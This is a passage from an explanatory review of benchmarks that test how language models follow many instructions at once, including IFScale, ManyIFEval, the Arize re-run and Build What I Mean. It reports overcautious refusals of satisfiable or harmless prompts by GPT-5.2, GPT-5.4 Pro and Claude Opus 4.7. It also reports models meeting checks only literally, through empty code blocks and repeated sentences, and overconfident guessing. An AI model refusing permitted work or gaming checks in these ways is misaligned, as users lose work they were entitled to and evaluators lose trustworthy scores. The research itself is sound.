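Other studies also found that reasoning helps. When Harada and colleagues gave o3-mini ten constraints, it met all of them 53% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 78% at its highest. Xu and colleagues saw GPT-OSS 120B's score on ComplexIF rise from 12.7% to 23.1%. A plan probably can't replace this reasoning, because a model that plans to write exactly 50 words may still need several drafts and recounts to do it.

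### Requirements that contradict each other

Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no response could satisfy, to test which constraint models would break. One kind bans the letter e and requires the word "telephone". Models included the required words between 73% and 100% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. When one constraint banned digits and another required them, models usually left the digits out. Models still included required words more often than they avoided a banned letter when the prompt contained up to six other constraints.

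Given contradictory constraints, a reasonable colleague would say the request was impossible or ask which constraint mattered more. The checkers can't reward this, because a response that points out the contradiction still breaks at least one constraint. The results show which constraints models drop, but not whether they handled the contradiction well.

A refusal also doesn't reliably indicate that a request is impossible. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed, even though these had passed the screening for contradictions. GPT-5.5 refused 17% of the prompts it failed, and the Llama models and Grok 4.1 refused under 1% of theirs. A user who gets a refusal from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 Pro might therefore benefit from asking again.

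### Predicting success from the number alone

Vasileva's constraints include puzzles and acrostics that few people would request. ManyIFEval, which Harada and colleagues released in 2025, uses simpler ones. The researchers chose 15 of IFEval's constraint types, leaving out those that were hard to combine or that models rarely satisfied, and allowed only compatible combinations. Each of 216 IFEval tasks appears ten times, with one to ten constraints, for a total of 2,160 prompts. The tasks themselves therefore don't get harder as constraints are added.

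| Model | All met, of 1 | All met, of 5 | All met, of 10 | Per-constraint rate with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 8% | 0% | 55% |

IFEval prompts contain one to three constraints, and a model's score on them is a poor guide to how well it follows longer lists. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B all score between 84% and 86% on IFEval. With ten constraints, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o met all of them about 20% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B only 2% of the time. These models are old, but the pattern is useful.

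Testing every combination would be impractical, so the researchers looked for a shortcut. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's results, with the number of constraints as its only input:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bk.

P is the probability of meeting all k constraints, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's results. If b is negative, the odds of success shrink by the same factor with each extra constraint. The regression doesn't use which constraints a prompt contains, yet it predicted success rates on new combinations to within about 10 percentage points. About 500 test prompts were enough for a stable estimate.

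Predictions beyond the tested range were less reliable. A regression fitted to prompts with up to nine constraints was off by an average of three points at ten, but one fitted to prompts with up to five was off by 15. How well an assistant handles short lists of constraints may therefore not reliably predict how it will handle long ones.

The number of constraints predicts performance well here partly because the researchers removed the most awkward ones. The pattern is less regular in *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions about videos. The rate at which ten models met every constraint fell from 57% with two constraints to 7.5% with eight, though only 12 samples had eight. Some models sometimes did better with more constraints than with fewer, because the longer lists happened to contain constraints that were easy for them.

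### Accumulation or interference

Researchers disagree about why success falls. Vasileva attributes the decline to accumulation, in which each added constraint is another chance to fail. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, attribute it to interference, in which following one instruction makes it harder to follow another.

Their benchmark puts up to 20 instructions in a prompt, drawn from a pool of 22. With 20 instructions, the share of instructions that models followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini wrote its answer in JSON as told but did not follow four others. The answer had no closing line beginning with "Summary:", no "Assumptions" heading and no short title, and it was not all in lower case.

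The two studies differ in ways that favour their own explanations:

| | Constraint Saturation Evaluation | Instruction Stacking Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Most constraints in a prompt | 12 | 20 |
| Contradictory combinations | screened out | left in |
| Models | 15 | 3 in the main test |
| Main result | how often all constraints are met | how often each instruction is followed |
| Pairs compared with | rates in prompts of the same size | rates when each instruction is alone |

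Vasileva screened out contradictory requirements before testing, which removed the most obvious kind of interference. Anand and Chattaraj left them in, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts. Of their 231 possible pairs of requirements, 15 can't be satisfied together. Nine of these involve JSON, and one combines a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150.

Based on the list of impossible pairs, any 20 of the 22 instructions include at least two that must fail. Even a perfect model could therefore follow only 16 to 18 of them (80% to 90%), and only by ignoring the JSON instruction whenever it appeared. A model that followed the JSON instruction could follow at most 12 of the 20 (60%). Contradictions could explain much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decline, but GPT-5-mini's 20% is far below either limit.

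Some compatible pairs of instructions were also hard to follow together. When given either instruction alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullet points or added an "Assumptions" section, but it never did both when given the two together. Anand and Chattaraj found 26 such pairs for this model, about 12% of those that could be satisfied. They also found 42 pairs that it followed together more often than expected. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts of the three models but the steepest decline, which they accept was caused by the accumulation of instructions rather than by more conflicts.

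The remaining disagreement is largely about what to measure. Both studies start from the same quantity for a pair of constraints A and B:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B).

Vasileva takes P(A) and P(B) from prompts with the same number of constraints and rescales the result into a correlation, φ, from −1 to 1. The average φ was 0.067, so failing one constraint was only weakly related to failing another. The highest values were for pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both a sentence count and an acrostic spelled by the first letters of its sentences.

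Anand and Chattaraj measure P(A) and P(B) on prompts that contain only one of the two instructions. Suppose a model always follows A or B when the prompt contains only that instruction, but follows each only 70% of the time, independently, when the prompt contains both. It then follows both 49% of the time. Vasileva's method gives a difference of 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0, which looks like no interference, while Anand and Chattaraj's method gives 0.49 − 1 × 1 = −0.51, which looks like a lot.

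A φ near zero shows that failures in the same response are mostly separate events, but adding constraints can still make each one harder to meet. In Vasileva's results, the average per-constraint success rate falls from about 71% to 29% as constraints are added.

ManyIFEval supports this reading. When Harada and colleagues predicted success on ten constraints by multiplying the rates at which models met each one alone, they were off by an average of 34 percentage points. When they instead used the rates at which models met each constraint alongside nine others, the error was two points. GPT-4o, for example, met an average of 94% of constraints given alone and 85% of those given with nine others. Raising these rates to the tenth power predicts success on 54% and 20% of prompts, and the measured rate was 21%. Success falls both because models meet each constraint less often when there are others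 and because each added constraint is another chance to fail. The second effect can be large even when the first is small. At high effort, o3-mini still met 98% of constraints when given ten at once, but it failed about a fifth of the prompts.

Kutomanov raises a problem for both sides. Each constraint on a text leaves fewer ways to meet the others, so a longer list is also a harder task. A lower score could reflect a limit in the model or the smaller number of acceptable responses, and these tests can't separate the two. In Kutomanov's example, from Harada and colleagues' coding benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line of code within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others. One of those five required a standard software licence, legal text that a model may well copy in with long lines. If that is the cause, a programmer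 could avoid the problem by adding line breaks, but might easily overlook it.

Failures caused by too many instructions need a different remedy from failures caused by contradictory ones. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list of instructions, merging those that overlapped and stating which should take priority in a conflict. On lists of eight to 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini's compliance rate rose by 11 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, with no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rewriting can't make it possible for a response to be both shorter than 50 words and longer than 150, so the person who wrote the list still has to choose between such instructions.

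### From these tests to ordinary requests

The thresholds in Vasileva's results are probably too pessimistic for everyday use, since most people never ask for sentences whose word counts form a palindrome. Vasileva describes 12 constraints as a stress test and suggests that real systems typically combine two to six broader requirements. Nobody gave the test to people, so it is unclear how many constraints a reasonable person could handle before falling below half.

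Another reason some models' scores are too low is that they often omitted the tags that the prompts required around the final answer, which the program used to find it. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the tags in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When the tags were missing, the program usually checked everything the model had written, including any reasoning, so a single note such as "avoid the letter j" would break the ban on j. A user could have found the answer without the tags, so these three models may handle more constraints than their thresholds suggest.

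Other scores may be too high, because the checkers accept literal compliance. When prompts asked for blocks of code, 82% of the passing responses contained an empty block. In another case, the word counts of seven sentences had to read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. A reader might well prefer the response from Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote out drafts and counted the words but failed because two of its three pairs of sentences differed in length by one word.

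Compounding also affects requirements that people commonly set. On the part of ComplexIF that covers tone, persona and similar instructions, the 14 models met 84% to 93% of individual requirements, however long the list was, according to scores from judge models. But the share of responses that met every requirement fell from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with 15 to 20. The office worker's email has only three requirements, but a company's style guide could easily have 15 or more.

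## Hundreds and thousands of simple requirements

Vasileva's longest prompts combine 12 different kinds of constraint. A list can grow much longer if every item is the same simple instruction. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. With 500 words, the best model included 68.9% of them. Less than a year later, several models could include all 500. But other models released around the same time broke at least one rule in almost every response when given 80 rules for a short essay.

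### A report with 500 required words

The benchmark, IFScale, takes its words from the annual reports that American companies file with the financial regulator. Researchers at the company Distyl AI removed near-synonyms and kept the 500 words that were hardest for a small model to produce. They range from "debt" and "churn" to "electromyography".

Each prompt lists between 10 and 500 of these words, in steps of ten. The words must appear exactly as given, so "customers" doesn't count as "customer". The report must also be coherent, and the model may not simply list the words. The researchers tested 20 models on five random selections of words for each list length and used a program to search the reports for the words. When a model refused, wrote a bare list or wrote a report that a judge model found incoherent, the researchers tried again, so the scores mostly leave out such failures.

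The scores are per-constraint rates. These are five of the models:

| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words | Words included out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | about 345 |
| o3 (high effort) | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | 314 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% | about 245 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% | 77 |
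| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% | about 43 |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to about 150 words or more and then fell quickly (threshold decay). GPT-4.1 declined at a fairly steady rate (linear decay). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off (exponential decay).

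Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the weakest models, included about 42 of the listed words whether the list had 100, 250 or 500, so its percentage fell only because the list got longer. Some of those words, such as "revenue" and "strategic", could easily appear in a business report written without the list, so the list may account for fewer than 42.

Some of the sharp falls look more like a change of approach than a limit on memory. When asked to include 250 words, o4-mini took over seven minutes on average and included 87% of them. With 500 words, it took 29 seconds and included 34%. A difference this large suggests the model did much less reasoning on the longer list, although response times also depend on how busy a provider's servers are.

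### Which words go missing

The researchers tested whether the order of the list matters by dividing the error rate in its last third by the error rate in its first third. A ratio of 1 means order makes no difference. For most models the ratio peaked when the list had around 150 to 200 words, with later words noticeably more likely to be left out, and fell back towards 1 as the list grew longer.

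The researchers interpret the fall in the ratio as a sign that overwhelmed models fail uniformly across the list. For the weakest models, much of the fall occurs because a high overall error rate limits how large the ratio can be. Llama 4 Scout missed about 93% of the words in the longest lists. Even if it had missed every word in the last two-thirds, it would have missed 80% in the first third, and the ratio would have been only 1.25.

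Putting the most important instructions first therefore makes sense in a list of 150, though not for every model. Kutomanov cites earlier work in which GPT-4 favoured words near the start of a list, while two small Llama models favoured words near the end.

The kind of error also changes with the length of the list. Models sometimes wrote a variant of a required word, such as "accountable" for "accountability", and sometimes omitted the word. GPT-4o wrote about two variants for every omission when given 50 words, but omitted 14 words for every variant when given 500. Many readers would accept a variant, so strict matching rates a model lower on short lists than they would, but most errors on long lists are real omissions.

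Most models' reports stayed coherent, according to a judge model that considered only writing quality and logic, but those from o3 and o4-mini got clearly worse. When given 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so to include them all, roughly every third word would have had to come from the list.

A coherent report isn't necessarily useful, however. The researchers include one by Grok 3 about an imaginary company that makes batteries, offers health insurance, runs supercentres and has obtained a court order to stop a competitor's sabotage. The sentences are readable, but it's hard to think of anyone who would want the report.

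### The 2026 re-run

In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) updated the test. Arize sells software for monitoring and evaluating AI agents and recommends it in the post, but it also released its code and data. It first repeated the original test on three older models, and its results were within three percentage points of the published ones on short lists and within about ten points on lists of 500 words.

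The newer models included an average of 100% of the 500 words, which means no report missed any and the all-constraint rate was also 100%. Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find where the models began to fail.

| Model | Performance on longer lists | Main problem as lists grow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from a dip at 4,000 | stops partway and objects to the task |
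| Gemini 3.1 Pro | very high up to 5,000 words | uses up its output on reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about half of 5,000 words | refuses, or leaves words out |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | starts to slip at 750 words and misses nearly half of 2,000 | leaves words out |

Arize concludes that the limit rose from 200 or 300 instructions to around 2,000 in a year. These figures are rough because the study made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the improvement is much too large to be sampling error.

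A report that must include 5,000 words is still missing about 50 on average if the model includes 99% of them. Unless the missing words were concentrated in a few bad reports, almost no report contained the full list, so the all-constraint rate was near zero. If misses were independent, a model could miss no more than about one word in 7,200 to have an even chance of including all 5,000. Someone who needs the full list can find the missing words with a simple search and ask the model to add them.

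### Would a reasonable person do the same?

Few people would agree to write a coherent report containing 5,000 unrelated words, especially since the prompt doesn't give the report a subject. GPT-5.5 sometimes replied, much as a person might, that it couldn't write a coherent full report within the practical limits of the interface.

They would probably say it before starting, though. GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote part of the report first and objected at the end, so a user had to read the whole response to discover that it was incomplete. The example Arize prints mentions 4,000 terms, so an unfinished report may also explain the dip at that length. IFScale's prompt includes an explicit instruction not to refuse, so even a sensible objection is a failure of literal compliance.

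Claude Opus 4.7's refusals are much harder to predict by imagining a person. Arize believes they came from a safety filter that reacts to combinations of words, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Longer lists were more likely to contain a combination that triggered the filter, and Arize still had to retry many prompts after removing suspicious words with a moderation tool. A person might ask why a business report needed the word "cyanide", but probably wouldn't mistake thousands of miscellaneous words for a dangerous request. A user has to know about the filter to predict these refusals, which means using Dennett's design stance.

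Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure falls in between. On lists of more than 5,000 words, it sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned little or no report. People also overprepare and miss deadlines, but a reasonable person running out of time would hand in what they had. DeepSeek V4 Pro's omissions are the most familiar of the four problems. Anyone working through 2,000 words would miss some, although a person ticking them off a list would be unlikely to miss nearly half.

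A model that responds in these ways gets no credit for the missing words, so a sensible objection scores no higher than a blank page. Claude's scores are a partial exception because Arize retried many of its refusals, so they mainly reflect the reports it did write.

### Why seven constraints can be harder than 5,000

GPT-5.5 includes 99% of 5,000 required words, yet in Vasileva's test it meets all its constraints less than half the time once there are seven. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is the share of individual constraints met, while the second is the share of responses that meet every constraint. The rest comes from differences in how hard the constraints are, which a count of instructions doesn't measure.

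A model that forgot to include "geothermal" can add a sentence about energy at the end of its report. In Vasileva's test, the response might also need an exact word count between 40 and 60, a set number of sentences, and sentences in alphabetical order. An extra sentence could violate all three requirements.

Goldstein and colleagues provide more direct evidence with LIFT-Bench, a set of 784 document-writing tasks. Most tasks come with an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For example, a section on the history of the ice hockey world championships might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The rest have no outline, so each constraint applies to the whole document.

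| Model | With an outline, most constraints | No outline, far fewer constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.92 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.71–0.74 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.47 | 0.68–0.73 |

Each score is the weighted share of the constraints that a model met. The three larger models did worse on the tasks without an outline, even though those tasks had roughly a tenth as many constraints. A model has more places to break a rule that covers a whole document. GPT-5 nano did better on the tasks without an outline, so the number of constraints still matters a great deal for a small model.

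Contradictions between constraints could also account for some of the difference. The researchers' program doesn't check all of a task's constraints against one another, and two constraints that would be compatible in separate sections may clash when both apply to the whole text.

### Eighty rules for a short essay

Real sets of standing instructions usually mix simple rules with a few about the response as a whole. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested such a mixture with between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules were always present:

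- a range for the number of words;
- an exact number of paragraphs;
- a particular first word;
- a particular closing sentence;
- no exclamation marks.

The remaining rules each required or banned a word. Each figure below is the share of 160 essays that broke no rule at all.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
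| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model wrote a single perfect essay.

The fall is larger than compounding alone would produce. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as it did with ten, and its misses had been independent, about 77% of its 40-rule essays would have been perfect (0.938⁴). Only 23.8% were. The rules should also have been easier on average in the list of 40, because the five harder rules about the whole essay made up only an eighth of it, compared with half of the list of ten.

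Eliav reports that the collapse by 80 rules also appears when only those five rules count. The long lists of words therefore led models to break rules that most of them had usually kept before. The essay's word limit may be the reason, since dozens of required words have to fit within it. IFScale has no such limit, which could help explain why models can include all 500 words there. The two tests also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

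Eliav also tried presenting the rules as a Markdown list, plain text, continuous prose and a table, in either the system prompt or the user's message. None of this prevented the collapse, and no format was reliably best. When 160 rules were moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

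Gemini 3.5 Flash also did much worse when 40 or more rules were given as prose or a table. Its responses often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like its own check of the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in a similar way on Arize's longest lists, which were many times longer.

A company with an 80-rule style guide should therefore expect nearly every response from models like these to break at least one rule. How much that matters depends on the rule and the document. A banned word may be trivial in a newsletter but serious in a legal notice.

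### A unit of load

If instructions differ so much in difficulty, comparing models requires a standard instruction. Kutomanov argues that even IFScale's instructions to include specific words aren't standard, because the words all have to fit into one coherent report.

Kutomanov instead uses rules that each replace one word with another. For example, "lake -> stone" means that every "lake" in the text must become "stone". The text is a meaningless sequence of short nouns, so the model doesn't need to understand a topic or write well. The replacement words never appear in the original text, and no rule affects another, so a program can work out the one correct answer and check every replacement.

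The study gave GPT-4o mini 2,958 such tasks, with between one and 256 rules, and checked 642,430 replacements. Kutomanov then fitted a formula for the log-odds of a correct replacement:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = starting level − costs of the load.

P is the probability that a replacement is correct, and the load has several parts:

- **The number of rules.** Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65.
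- **A rule's place in the list.** The first eight rules cost almost nothing, but the odds for rules 65 to 128 were only about a third of those for the first. They did not recover near the end of the list.
- **The share of words to replace.** With eight rules and only eight different words in the text, the model got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, although the text was longer.
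- **The length of the text and the position within it.** Replacements became less reliable in longer texts and later in the answer.

Kutomanov uses this formula to calculate an "instruction capacity" of 37 to 38 rules at a 95% standard, with a margin of error of about six. This figure is for a short text with few replacements. When every word needs replacing, the capacity drops to 18 or 19.

The capacity is better understood as an index for comparing models than as the number of rules at which one replacement in 20 goes wrong. Kutomanov adds up the log-odds lost to every rule's place in the list and finds where the total uses up the available log-odds, but any single replacement uses only one rule. According to the fitted formula, a replacement in a list of 37 rules would be correct far more than 95% of the time under the same easy conditions.

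In a third of the tasks, GPT-4o mini also lost its place in the text by skipping or merging lines or stopping early, which ruined every replacement after that point. Once Kutomanov accounted for the length of the text and the share of words to replace, the number of rules made no difference to how often this happened. A user who saw such an answer might blame the number of rules when the real problem was the length of the text.

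Kutomanov hopes eventually to express the load of any prompt in these units. So far the study covers only one model, the July 2024 GPT-4o mini, and there is no way to convert a number of word-replacement rules into an equivalent number of ordinary instructions. On IFScale, the same model included only 66% of the words when it had to fit 50 into a report. Someone with 30 instructions in a system prompt still has to test them on the model they plan to use.

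## Build What I Mean and instructions that leave something out

The benchmarks described so far mostly grade requirements stated in the prompt, but people making ordinary requests leave a lot out. Suppose the office worker's email is an invitation to a meeting on 14 March, with replies due by 7 March, and she again asks the assistant to cut it to three sentences and "keep the date". A colleague would keep the meeting date, and might keep both dates to be safe. Keeping only the reply deadline would be literal compliance, which means doing what the words of a request say. She wanted intended compliance, which means doing what the person who wrote the request wanted. The reader's forecast is about intended compliance, because a reasonable person fills in what a request leaves out.

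### What listeners infer

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people understand more than a speaker says. Speakers and listeners normally cooperate, and each expects the other to follow certain rules, such as giving as much information as the other needs and no more. In an example from *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026), one person thinks Vienna is in Germany and another replies, "Yes, and Paris is in Portugal!" The reply is so obviously false that the first person takes it as a correction.

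People interpret omissions in a similar way. If someone asks for a green block to be put on another green block and then for three blocks to be stacked to the left, most people would make the three blocks green, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned any other colour.

The speaker can cancel this inference by adding "and make those red" without contradicting herself, whereas adding "and make it two blocks" would contradict the word "three". Linguists use this test to separate what a listener infers from what the words mean. Inferences can also fail because the speaker was careless. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus point out that people often give more or less information than they ideally would, and argue that listeners adjust their expectations to the particular speaker.

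### The block-building game

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make such inferences and whether they stop relying on them when a speaker proves unreliable. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 built structures on a nine-by-nine grid by listing the colour and coordinates of each block. The instructions came from two simulated speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, and some left out a colour or a number. One instruction called for a stack of four green blocks and then blue blocks beside it, but did not give the number of blue blocks.

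The default guess is that the missing colour or number matches the previous step, so the blue stack should have four blocks. This is always right for Pia but usually wrong for Lisa:

| Speaker | Complete instructions | Incomplete, default right | Incomplete, default wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Lisa | 8 | 4 | 8 |

After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had intended, so it could learn how far to trust her. The researchers made Lisa's default right some of the time so that she would seem careless. In a pilot study with people, Mayn found that some participants thought the speaker was being deliberately unhelpful when the default was always wrong.

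Bila and colleagues left out DeepSeek-R1 because it did badly on complete instructions, and Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 because both were almost always fully confident, even when an instruction was incomplete. Models in general may therefore be worse at noticing omissions than the three that remained.

### What the models built and how sure they were

In the first experiment, the models rated their certainty from 1 to 4 after each structure. All three built the correct structure for more than 95% of the complete instructions, whoever the speaker was. When Pia left something out, they usually chose the default, although nobody had told them how to fill the gaps. The confidence figures here come from the study's regression and cover only incomplete instructions.

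| Model | Chose default, Pia | Chose default, Lisa | Confidence, Pia | Confidence, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 2.92 | 2.62 |

With Pia, someone who expected the models to do what a reasonable builder would do would have been right about nine times in ten.

Guessing something other than the default didn't help much with Lisa. The colour she left out could be any of four others, and the number she left out could be one higher or one lower. If she used these alternatives equally often, no other guess would be right more often than the default, which was right a third of the time. A sensible builder would keep the default but become much less confident. GPT-5.1 did lose confidence, but Claude still rated its certainty at 3.25 out of 4 on structures that were mostly wrong.

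Mayn gave the same kind of task to 80 people, who deliberately departed from the default on only about 6% of incomplete instructions. Their confidence fell over time with the careless speaker and rose with the reliable one. *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, by Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, had reported the same pattern among 96 people in a simpler game, in which a partner used a single colour or shape to pick out one of three objects. Of the models, GPT-5.1 behaved most like these people. Gemini continued to treat Pia as unreliable after working with Lisa, to a degree that was unusual among people.

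### When a question is worth its cost

Build What I Mean, the second experiment, replaced the ratings with a chance to ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Another model always answered the questions correctly.

Let p be the chance that the default is right. The expected scores are then

guess: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

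ask: 10 − 5 = 5.

The second line assumes that the builder uses the answer correctly. Asking is better when 5 is greater than 20p − 10, that is, when p is below 75%.

| Speaker | Chance the default is right | Expected points from guessing | Points from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| Lisa | 33% | −3.3 | 5 |

The best strategy is never to ask Pia and always to ask Lisa. A builder has to find out which speaker is which, but can do so quickly. Suppose it knows there are two such speakers and begins with even odds on each. The default then has a 67% chance of being right, so asking is worthwhile. If the answer differs from the default, the speaker must be Lisa. If it matches, the odds become three to one in favour of Pia and the next default has an 83% chance of being right, so the builder should stop asking for now. Nobody told the models how the speakers differed, so a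 few extra questions would have been reasonable.

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this calculation. It defines expected regret as how far, on average, the best available action falls short of the action one would choose with full information. In the block game, a wrong guess scores 20 points less than a right one, so the expected regret of guessing is 20(1 − p). Asking a question loses 5 points, so it is worthwhile when expected regret is greater than 5, which again means p is below 75%.

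People are less exact, so Tsvilodub and colleagues use a gradual threshold:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(R − c))).

R is the expected regret, c is the regret at which someone is as likely to ask as not, and τ sets how sharply the chance of asking rises around that point. The formula was fitted to the choices of 125 people, who imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the bartender knew little about the customer's taste, people tended to list all the drinks if there were four, and were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if there were eight.

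In another experiment, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. People were much more willing to ask for clarification when there were two cabinets than when there was one, but a third made no difference. They were also somewhat more willing to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. By the same reasoning, an assistant that is unsure which date to keep should usually shorten the email without asking, since the user can correct a draft in seconds. It should ask first if it is about to send the invitation to 200 people.

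### What the models asked

This table shows the average number of questions each model asked each speaker. Each model's points depend on its accuracy and how many questions it asked over a session of 40 instructions. The last three rows show what a builder that made no other mistakes would score.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
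| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Always asks when something is missing | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

None of the models came close to the best strategy. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, while Gemini asked about nearly every omission, whoever made it. Gemini built more structures correctly but earned fewer points, because it lost about 119 points by asking questions, half of them to Pia. Claude did best but still asked Pia more than eight unnecessary questions.

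Half of the people in Mayn's study asked at least one question, and those who did averaged 5.5 questions for the reliable speaker and 7.4 for the careless one. The participants had no points at stake and knew that nobody would answer, so their results aren't directly comparable with the models'. The results do show that people ask more questions when they have reason to distrust a speaker.

Bila and colleagues conclude that models can detect an unreliable speaker without acting on it. GPT-5.1 is the clearest case, since its confidence fell most with Lisa and it asked her no questions. But the ratings and the questions come from separate sessions, and a rating of 2.75 out of 4 isn't a probability. If GPT-5.1 still gave its guesses a better than 75% chance of being right, not asking was consistent with that estimate, and the fault was overconfidence. The totals also imply only four sessions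 per model, which is enough to distinguish Gemini's habit from GPT-5.1's, but Claude's one extra question for Lisa could easily be chance.

Asking a question didn't always lead to a correct structure. Gemini got 23 of 160 structures wrong. If it handled complete instructions as well as it did in the first experiment, at least 20 of the 23 errors came from incomplete instructions, and it had asked about almost all of those. A user who answers an assistant's question should still check the result.

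When they compared the two speakers at the end of the rating sessions, all the models rated Pia easier to follow but reported that Lisa left things out more often, although each had done so 12 times. A builder that draws this conclusion has no reason to treat Pia's omissions differently from Lisa's.

### Questions in other kinds of work

Other studies have found both of these habits. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined AI agents that research a question and write up the answer. When a query lacked important information, the agents mostly didn't notice. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. That may be sensible for a short answer, because the user can correct the assumption, but a wrong assumption wastes more time if the agent has already written a long report.

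Telling a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't necessarily help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted to do this either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training worked better. One part of the reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and another depends on whether the query was ambiguous.

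*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

Scale Labs therefore grades agents with an F1 score, as Wen and colleagues did for judge models. Here precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern real obstacles, and recall is the share of obstacles it asks about:

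F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If we count all of Lisa's omissions as obstacles and none of Pia's, a model that asks about every omission would have 50% precision, 100% recall and a score of 0.67, while GPT-5.1 would score zero.

Some instructions leave out details that have no default. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes requests that could mean more than one thing from those that are clear but lack a necessary fact. "Keep the date" could refer to either of two dates in an email, and the rest of the email may show which. But if someone asks how much of a medicine to give a child and doesn't mention the child's weight, an assistant can't work out the weight by inferring what they meant.

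### PILAPS and remarks that mean something else

The models in the block game were good at filling gaps, but other evidence suggests that many models take people too literally. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about what a speaker means, in English and Mandarin Chinese. In one question, Dan accidentally trips Scott while some boys are playing. Scott gets angry, and Dan says, "Everybody's being wild." The right answer is that Dan means it wasn't his fault, while the literal answer is that all the boys were careless.

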